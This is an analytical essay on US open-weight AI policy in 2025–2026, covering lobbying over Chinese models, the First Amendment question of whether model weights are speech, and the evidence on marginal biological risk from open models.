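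Within days, the news site Axios reported that officials were again looking at ways to limit the use of Chinese models. According to the summary of that report in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), they were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, which might discourage companies from using the models without an outright ban. The Commerce Department had also considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List in 2025. Such a listing probably would not amount to a ban, although press accounts treated it as one, because anyone can download the weights. The developer Zhipu was on the list in 2026, and its weights were still publicly available.

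Senior officials also accused Chinese developers of theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on companies that used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to copy American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable and trained K3 on Nvidia servers that it was not allowed to have. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation".

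On July 22, nearly 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, wrote to President Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick through the newly formed Little Tech Association. They wanted the United States to produce leading open-weight models and American companies to keep using those that foreign developers had already published, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. They proposed targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Harry Godfrey, the association's executive director, asked for a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer. CAIP had used much the same image for its own thresholds.

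According to IT之家's *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the letter, the start-ups described the loss of foreign models as a tax on intelligence that would raise their costs while competitors abroad kept using the same models. They added that a ban on American use would not stop the models from spreading. Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and that the survivors would have to pay Anthropic. His number is a guess, and he had money at stake, but a later House investigation found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

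Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to promote *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), an open letter defending open models. Its 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. Masnick (*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026) credits Nvidia with leading the effort, Willison (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026) credits Microsoft, and Fortune (2026) names both.

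The signers asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared data and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying and to address the copying through narrower legal and commercial measures. They admitted that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws.

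The letter does not mention China, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, so its signatories asked for less than the start-ups did. A government could meet much of the letter's request by promoting American open models and exempting them from every rule while still blocking Kimi K3, but the Little Tech Association would then have lost its main demand.

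The absence of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from the first list of signers soon drew attention. OpenAI later signed, followed by Google and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. Anthropic did not sign, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on July 27 that he opposed a ban and favoured chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests. Microsoft counted more than 270 signers by August 3. Its *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) ends with a longer list that also includes Amazon, EleutherAI and GitHub.

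Commercial interest explains many of the signatures. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, noted that open models bring in customers for Nvidia's chips and give companies that build on other people's models, such as Replit, lower prices and more control. K3, for example, takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per weight, so most users have to rent machines from a cloud company or pay a host to run it. CoreWeave, Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten and other companies that sell these services signed.

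OpenAI's motive is less obvious, since it mainly sells access to closed models. Forlini suggested that it feared government control over which models a company could offer. In June, the administration had in effect forced two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) gave a simpler explanation in *AI #179 Part 2*, that OpenAI and Google lost nothing by signing. The letter does not commit its signers to publish any weights. In the same week, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, OpenAI researchers helped shape a petition for international tools to slow AI development if it moves beyond human control. The two positions are compatible, but OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of whether it would defend the publication of a dangerous model.

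### How the coalition changed

Several of the AI Alliance's founding companies also signed the 2026 letter. The most important newcomers were large companies that had not joined the alliance.

| Organisations | AI Alliance, December 2023 | Open-weights letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Dell, ServiceNow, the Linux Foundation | Founding members | First signers |
| AMD, Intel, Red Hat, Together AI, LangChain | Founding members | Later signers |
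| Nvidia, Microsoft | Not founding members | First signers |
| OpenAI, Google | Not founding members | Later signers |
| Anthropic | Not a founding member | Did not sign |
| Yale, Berkeley, NASA | Founding members | Did not sign |

Nvidia's position changed more than Microsoft's, which changed less than the table suggests because its subsidiary GitHub had already argued against restrictions in 2024. The newcomers brought more money and better access to the White House. Academics and journalists had signed Mozilla's statement, but the 2026 list includes neither and consists almost entirely of companies. The main exceptions are a few non-profits, such as Mozilla and EleutherAI.

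The start-ups had more than one lobby. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator helped launch, also claimed to speak for "Little Tech" but is separate from the Little Tech Association. It was among the first 25 signers of Nvidia's letter. Y Combinator supported both groups and signed Nvidia's letter under its own name, so adding together the signers of the two July letters would count some organisations twice.

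The campaigns used similar arguments for different purposes. In 2023, the signers defended developers' freedom to publish against rules that might cover future models. In 2026, they were partly defending their own access to models that others had already published. They could therefore point to concrete losses, but opponents could also accuse them of helping a foreign rival.

### US policy by December 2026

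Washington soon treated American and Chinese open models differently. Trump's executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary process to evaluate advanced models before release, and stated that the section on this process did not authorise mandatory licensing. In early August, the administration presented the details to the leading companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that makers of closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities would submit them to the government for testing, while open models from American companies would be exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also described the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

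CAIP's permits would have been hardest for open developers to obtain, but the 2026 review process covered only their closed competitors. Although the review was voluntary, executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky. By October, the administration had still not published the framework, which Conner (2026) was calling a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

The exemption came eleven days after Nvidia's letter, but the letter may not have caused it. The administration had endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and Lutnick had already met developers to discuss how American models could catch up with China's. Mowshowitz thought the success of K3 and other Chinese models had prompted both the meetings and the letter. The government could offer companies a better American model, stop them from using the Chinese ones, or do both.

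Congress and federal agencies moved both to support American open models and to counter Chinese ones. In a July 30 letter, quoted in his office's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), Senator Tom Cotton pressed Lutnick to act against the spread of Chinese models. In September, lawmakers advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). In October, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A month later, the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The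 Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials also discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

None of these measures banned publication. By early December 2026, American developers could still publish weights without a federal permit, and private companies could generally use Chinese weights. The start-ups had kept their access, though those that sold to the government had reason to worry. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described two proposals pending in October. One would bar federal agencies from buying software built on Chinese models. The other, in the Senate's defence bill, would keep models from ten named Chinese developers out of the Defense Department, along with any model substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation, compression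 or merging.

On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP published a joint investigation of how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models. DoorDash had signed the July letter. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees made twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Contractors would need to know the origin of every model in their products to comply with the ban. The committees acknowledged that this would be hard, because a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

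## The free-speech objection

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called CAIP's bill an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government rule that blocks expression before publication. American courts presume such rules unconstitutional under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If Duffield was right, judges would have blocked the bill's permits for publishing weights, whatever its merits as policy.

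Mowshowitz replied that Duffield was crying wolf. He wanted people to warn him about unconstitutional bills, but only people with well-calibrated judgment. That is a complaint about the critic, and it leaves the argument unanswered. Set out in premises, the argument is:

1. Publishing computer code is expression that the First Amendment protects.
2. Model weights are like code in the ways that matter.
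3. A rule that requires a permit before publication is a prior restraint.
4. The government's reasons for restricting weights do not meet the test that courts apply to such restraints.

The Abundance Institute told NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment constrains the government's ability to limit the publication and use of open models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, made the case in more detail in its March 27 filing. It argued that a court would probably treat any licence required before the wide release of weights as a prior restraint, and that the licence would almost certainly fail without strong procedural safeguards. Duffield made no exception for licences with such safeguards.

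### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption software much like weapons, and programmers needed a licence to share it worldwide. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish either the source code or the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that the code was speech and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

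In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, on narrower grounds. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the panel protected source code because cryptographers use it to express ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. The panel declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs after translating the source code. The licensing scheme also lacked procedural safeguards, which the Center for Democracy & Technology describes as the final reason it failed.

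The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The larger group never ruled. The 1999 opinion therefore has no legal force, although judges and advocates still cite its reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But the court also considered what encryption code does when someone runs it, so it applied a test called intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, the government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must restrict no more speech than that interest requires. It must also show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will reduce them.

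The Center for Democracy & Technology describes *Junger* as a ruling against the government, which is only partly right. The Sixth Circuit reversed a judgment in the government's favour, but it sent the case back to the lower court because officials had meanwhile changed the export rules, and it did not decide whether the old or new rules were valid. *Junger* therefore supports the premise that source code is protected, but does not show that requiring a licence to publish it is always unlawful.

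In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued a magazine publisher who had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be expressive, observing that a novel encoded entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. But it upheld the order against publishing the program because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it conveyed. Objectors can therefore cite *Corley* to argue that unreadable files can be speech, but the ruling also supports their opponents' argument that a court may still stop someone from posting them.

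Later decisions mostly favored the government. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists cases in which courts upheld restrictions on code for making untraceable guns and an indictment for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions. The judges disagreed about whether the software was speech, but each time they found the government's interest strong enough to justify regulating it.

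Duffield's word "unprecedented" is wrong, because encryption developers needed permission to publish their code a generation earlier. The courts never finally settled whether such a requirement was lawful.

### Weights compared with source code

Bernstein wrote Snuffle for people to read and for computers to run. The training process, not a person, sets a model's weights, and nobody can read them. Rozenshtein compared a toy model's source code with its weights and found that anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot say what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. He concluded that weights are mainly instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agreed and likened weights to object code. They thought the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write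 and discuss them.

The Center for Democracy & Technology concedes much of this. In its filing, it describes weights as closer to a very complex database than to code, and accepts that courts may care that people cannot read them. But it argues that weights may be more expressive than encryption software, because they reflect an enormous amount of human language and imagery. A user who "reads" them with the right software receives expressive content, and courts have recognised a right to receive information as well as to give it.

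*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the best case that a language model's weights are speech. It separates the algorithms, which tell a computer what to do, from the weights, which are data encoding a collection of human writing that the developer has chosen and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis thinks the weights carry a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. He limits this argument to language models and would treat a model of protein folding like any other scientific data.

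Paradis also answers the point about reading. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable, but the music or text they carry is still speech. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks unreadability settles the question. But unlike a disc player, which returns the song the musician recorded, a model produces new text that its developer never chose and may not have imagined. The same weights can also operate software that attacks a computer network. A government can worry about that attack without objecting to any views of the developer that the weights reflect. A judge who accepted everything Paradis says about curation could therefore still follow *Corley* and allow a restriction on what the weights do.

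Researchers exchange and study weights, and hundreds of publications depend on open models. Rozenshtein argues that this doesn't make weights speech, using an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, nearly every object and act would be speech, because each conveys information about itself.

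Kerr's example shows that being worth studying is not enough to make something protected speech. The example applies less well when a research group publishes a paper with its training code and weights so that others can check the findings. The weights are then part of a scientific exchange, as Snuffle's code was, and a ban on publishing only the weights would prevent some of the checking. Rozenshtein considers the comparison with scientific data but replies that people mainly use weights to run models. That is true of most downloads, though perhaps not of those by laboratories that study how models work.

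He also accepts two exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, just as a government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights to protest AI regulation, though he thinks the government could still win if its interest was important and unrelated to suppressing the protest.

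### Limits on training, hosting and use

Objectors have their strongest case against a publication ban, because it stops a developer from passing something to the public. Gladstone's upper limit on computing power would have stopped a developer from training a model, which looks more like a rule about conduct. Paradis would apply the strictest test to both, comparing a limit on a language model's size to a limit on the resolution of images. But a compute limit applies equally to models of every viewpoint and to those that produce no language, so a court could easily see it as a rule about industrial activity.

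Gladstone's idea most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge was a minor one, a possible block on publishing research into more efficient training. Scientific papers are plainly speech. Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety organisations and favour government approval of advanced models, concluded that classifying such research would be a classic prior restraint. A government would find such a block much harder to defend than a restriction on weights.

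A host such as Hugging Face could also raise the free-speech objection, because the Center for Democracy & Technology applies it to distributors as well as creators. Rules on particular uses of AI are less vulnerable to the objection. The group says in its filing that the government has broad power to regulate AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and even more freedom over what it buys. The 2026 proposals to keep Chinese models out of federal purchasing would therefore be hard to defeat on free-speech grounds.

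A ban on downloading Chinese weights would be harder to defend than a purchasing rule. Moonshot AI, a foreign company publishing in Beijing, could not claim First Amendment rights, but Americans could claim a right to receive what it publishes. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected people's right to receive foreign political propaganda by mail. CAIP's weights permit would have raised a similar issue domestically because it covered possession, including by people who only wanted to download a model. Under either the ban or the permit, the downloader would still have to persuade a court that weights are something like speech.

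The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, has also applied its argument to closed models. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. EFF responded on June 18 that "code is speech" and that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as the old encryption rules. It accepted that the cybersecurity risks might justify limited regulation if the rules were rational and evenhanded. The Cato Institute also said that AI tools are speech because they represent their developers' views and choices.

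In court filings that year, EFF argued instead that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's models for autonomous killing and domestic spying. Retaliating against a company for its public position can violate the First Amendment whether or not its models are speech. In October, Londono (2026) returned to the wider worry that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* A permit system would give officials another such power, and an agency could delay a critic's application while citing safety.

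### The test for a prior restraint

If weights are speech, an outright publication ban would face a test that is nearly impossible to pass. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart asked in a concurring opinion whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people, and lawyers often treat that as the standard.

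The government has met a test of that kind at least once. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a district court stopped a magazine from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, and no higher court reviewed the decision. The ruling helps advocates of restrictions because the judge put preventing an irreversible catastrophe above the right to publish. But the effects of a hydrogen bomb were well known, and Mark and Scher acknowledge that there is no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even an existential one. The way the case ended is also discouraging for anyone who wants to restrict American weights while foreign developers publish comparable ones.

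A licensing system can survive a free-speech challenge more easily than a ban. Mark and Scher identify four safeguards that courts look for: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. CAIP's bill did reasonably well on prompt decisions and judicial review but badly on the other two. Because the agency controlled the scoring, a developer could not easily predict the result. The developer also had to supply evidence that its system was safe, whereas a licensing law for speech should make the government justify a refusal.

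If weights are protected speech, the bill as written would probably have failed, and Duffield's conclusion is right even if his tone is exaggerated. Congress could have fixed some of the defects by writing the standards into the statute and shifting the burden of proof. These changes would have weakened the bill considerably, because CAIP wanted the agency to be able to refuse a model before anyone fully understood the threat.

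If a court sees the licence as regulating what weights do, the safeguards may not all be necessary. Courts are more lenient with rules that ignore the content of speech, such as limits on when and where a parade can take place. It is unclear whether an AI safety rule would count as one of these. A FLOP threshold ignores a model's output, which would help the government, but the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that compute does not clearly correspond to any specific risk. A test for bioweapons assistance fits the danger much better, but the examiner has to read the model's output, and a judge could call that regulation by content. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. A drafter who fixes either weakness may therefore make the other worse.

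### The case for a narrow rule

The best defence of restrictions concerns a narrower law than CAIP's. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and fellow law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield defended California's SB 1047 as it stood in mid-2024, though they disagreed about whether it was good policy. The bill restricted the publication of weights only when a developer could not certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extreme abilities, such as enabling biological weapons that cause mass casualties. The developer then had to take precautions that would probably rule out an open release.

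Salib and his co-authors argue that the rule regulates weights for a dangerous function, and that courts have already allowed this kind of regulation for source code, which is more expressive. Preventing mass deaths is clearly an important interest, since judges have accepted much smaller ones, including access to television broadcasts. The rule could be valid even if no developer managed to comply for some time. In a dry year, a state may ban open fires to prevent wildfires, even though the ban also stops protesters from burning effigies. They would object if officials rejected applications without reading them or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet.

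CAIP's bill was further from this model, because it could require permits for a system with no dangerous ability, and its rubrics counted against open weights regardless of test results. CAIP could say that it wrote the rubrics for safety, not to stop open releases. But a court that required a close fit between danger and restriction would have found SB 1047 easier to uphold.

Mark and Scher also cite a precedent for acting before the harm is certain. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution, without having to prove that the organisations were about to attack. The comparison with open weights has a serious weakness, because the case concerned help coordinated with named foreign groups, and the Court said that the law did not cover independent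 speech. A developer that publishes a model for everyone does not coordinate with the few people who misuse it.

The defence also depends on facts, because *Junger* requires the government to show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. The NTIA inquiry did not find enough evidence in 2024 to justify restricting weights, and a court would ask what had changed since. The government could point to newer models with demonstrated dangerous abilities, but its case would be weaker if Americans could download equally capable foreign models. For a narrow rule, this factual dispute would probably matter more than whether weights resemble code.

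### Courts and scholars in 2025 and 2026

No court has ruled on a ban on publishing model weights. As of early December 2026, there was no such federal ban to challenge. In November, Meyers (2026) asked in the Lawfare article *Where the Weight Lies* what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

The closest rulings concern what models write and what developers must disclose. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a chatbot, a federal judge was "not prepared" to hold at an early stage that a language model's output is speech. Lyons reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) that the case settled without a definitive answer. Lyons thinks many chatbot outputs are protected, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls the judge's reasoning contrary to law and logic. Even if they are right about outputs,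 weights could still lack protection. For example, the government may regulate a printing press for fire safety even though the newspapers it prints are speech.

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI had argued that the law forced it to speak. LawAI reports that the law remained in effect while xAI appealed, but the judge saw a distinct possibility that the company would eventually win. The case suggests that judges take AI companies' First Amendment claims seriously even when a law leaves the companies free to publish their models, but it does not settle how courts should classify weights.

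Scholars have not settled whether model weights are speech. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue that weights are mainly functional and that releasing them is conduct, not speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds the question unclear and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. A legislature would lose little by doing so, and the protections would help the law survive if a court decided that weights are speech. If the court decided otherwise, clear criteria, deadlines and quick access to a judge would still protect developers from an arbitrary agency.

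## Whether published weights add danger

A government that restricts model weights has to show a court or voters that the restriction prevents some harm. This requires evidence of marginal risk, the danger that publication itself adds. Showing that a published model can explain something dangerous isn't enough, because a library may explain it too.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess whether published weights add danger, two weeks before Gladstone's plan became public. An analyst should name the threat and the attacker, describe the risk that exists without open models, and describe the defences. The analyst should then give evidence that open models add to that risk, assess how easily the defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against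 these six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They added that the gaps left those studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but didn't make them wrong.

Several of the 25 authors worked at GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mozilla or Meta, which opposed restrictions, but their findings don't all favour open models. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a laptop or a phone. CAIP's bill would not have covered these models because they are far too small, so its permits would not have prevented the harm with the best evidence in 2024. The permits were meant to prevent catastrophes, for which evidence is much harder to get.

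### The choice of baseline

NTIA defined marginal risk strictly in its report to the President, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). A risk counted only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already published.

The added risk from publishing a model can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a developer publishes a model about as good as last year's best closed one, and someone removes its refusals. Compared with a search engine, the added risk is everything AI contributes to an attack. Compared with closed models, it is only the help their safeguards would have blocked, so if those safeguards are weak, publication appears to add little. Compared with older open models, it is only the improvement since the last open release.

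The last comparison hides risk that builds up over successive releases. If each new open model raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% over its predecessor, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was. A regulator who always used the latest open model as the baseline would never find a reason to act. If the regulator instead always used a world without AI, they would blame each new model for dangers that stopping it could no longer prevent. NTIA saw part of the problem and warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

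Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the method doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, which were half of Gladstone's case for its plan.

### 1a3orn's review of the biological evidence

Safety advocates warned most often that a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon. 1a3orn checked the evidence for this in *Propaganda or Science* in late 2023, starting with a 2023 policy paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn followed every citation in it about biological risk.

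1a3orn judged the sources by two principles. Under the principle of substitution, a model adds danger only if it supplies information that people can't easily get elsewhere. Under the blocker principle, lacking that information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium, so governments restrict uranium rather than physics textbooks. If most of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in materials and laboratory work, a model that saves people the reading makes the weapon only slightly easier to make.

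Some of the citations were only background on what language models could do. Others led to statements by AI companies. Anthropic had written that experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and that models without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster than the internet alone would. It said the effect was small at the time but likely to become serious within two or three years. 1a3orn accepted this as some evidence, the best in the set, but objected that nobody outside the company could see the underlying data.

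Most of the remaining citations led to one experiment, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023). Three groups of students without graduate training in the sciences questioned several chatbots about how someone might cause a pandemic, and the researchers reported the chatbots' answers. No group tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show whether the chatbots had helped, although policy papers cited it as evidence that they had.

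A second study, by some of the same researchers, came out while 1a3orn was writing. Participants with college to graduate-level knowledge of biology questioned Meta's ordinary Llama 2 and a version that the researchers had trained on virology papers and trained not to refuse requests. The researchers compared the chat logs with a checklist of the information an attacker would need, and found that participants had obtained some of it but not all. Again, there was no group with internet access alone. The researchers had compiled the checklist themselves from public sources, which showed that experts could find the information but didn't show whether novices could.

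1a3orn concluded that nothing in this chain of citations, apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, could have produced the finding that open models were safe. This is the most damaging part of the review. An experiment without a comparison group would have looked alarming whether or not chatbots added anything. (1a3orn also drew an inference from the fact that one foundation had funded much of the work.)

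### What the researchers and commenters replied

One of the second study's authors replied in the comments and settled the methodological dispute in 1a3orn's favour, agreeing that a group using Google would have made the work much more rigorous. The author said the team had considered including one but decided against it. The author also agreed that the study did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

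The author still maintained that future open models would give more people access to dangerous pathogens. On this view, a capable model is useful less for the facts it stores than for cheap expert help, such as explaining a difficult idea or helping when an experiment fails. The author asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on ordinary biology research over the next three to ten years, and said that those who wouldn't needed to explain why weapons research would be different.

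1a3orn replied that most of a beginner's laboratory questions are innocent, so a closed model would answer them too. If the danger comes from ordinary tutoring, banning open weights would leave most of it in place. This is a good objection to treating open models as a special case, but it applies only if an attacker needs nothing beyond innocent questions. A closed service can also look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

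Other commenters complained that the review attacked a claim nobody had made. The policy paper denied in a footnote that existing models were already too risky, and recommended that developers assess each model and withhold it if the risks outweighed the benefits. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to this distinction, but pointed out that the paper predicted dangers at an unspecified time while asking for policies soon. The second study called for liability and compulsory insurance against catastrophes, not a ban. 1a3orn thought the insurance requirement would amount to a ban in practice, because almost nobody would have published open-source software in 1995 under such a rule.

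The two sides also disagreed about the scale of the harm. 1a3orn noted that the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and suggested that faster cures for cancer could outweigh even a hundred such attacks. Critics answered that the main worry is a pandemic, which can start from a single release of a pathogen and kill millions. They also thought that an open model good enough to speed up cancer research could probably help an attacker too.

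Another reply was that researchers can't publish their best evidence, because a convincing account of how a novice might succeed would help novices succeed. This is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but secrecy leaves legislators unable to tell a well-founded warning from a mistaken one. A government can partly solve this by letting experts with security clearances who doubt the danger examine the evidence.

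Two better experiments soon followed, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI, and Kapoor and colleagues cited both in February 2024. Each compared people using a language model with people using only the internet. Neither found a significant difference in access to the information an attacker would need.

### The NTIA inquiry

NTIA received 332 comments. Some, like GitHub's, opposed restrictions. Several safety advocates wanted limits on publication, among them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Californian group that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control.

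MIRI wrote that current systems probably weren't capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk. It wanted to set a precedent for later systems that a developer should publish weights only if it can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. To test for misuse, evaluators would try to get dangerous help from the model, using every available technique to improve it. If they failed, and had good reason to think they had drawn out its full abilities, the developer might treat the model as safe.

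But MIRI also said that nobody could yet determine the full abilities of a model, and that later improvements might reveal more. The developer of a highly capable model therefore could not have met MIRI's standard with the methods of 2024, and the standard would have been a de facto ban until someone invented better ones. MIRI acknowledged that this would hinder outside researchers who use open weights to study safety, and proposed that the government instead arrange limited access for them to the inner workings of powerful models.

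According to NTIA, restrictions might keep dangerous models from terrorists and hostile states, but they could also slow safety research and push investment abroad, and the risk would remain if other countries kept publishing weights. NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the information already on the internet, and it considered the added risk of hacking unclear.

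NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence neither justified restrictions on publishing model weights nor showed that restrictions would never be appropriate. It admitted that studies of published models provide little evidence about future ones, and that proof of danger might come only after a dangerous model was public.

NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. The best closed models usually show what open models will be able to do later, and NTIA called the interval between them the "policymaking runway". The government would track the length of this runway, choose warning signs for each risk and decide in advance how to respond to them. Possible responses included restricting access to weights. NTIA said the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, and recommended building it.

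This is a better plan than waiting for an attack, but it works only if testing moves faster than open development. It also requires an official to act on a test result before anyone has been hurt, which critics of permits had objected to all along.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment that 1a3orn had found missing, conducted in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

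The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, one of which was growing cells.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

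The P value is the probability of a gap at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, AI did not help people finish the core tasks. It may have helped them grow cells, which AI users also did about six days sooner. A higher share of AI users also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the blocker principle, since much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

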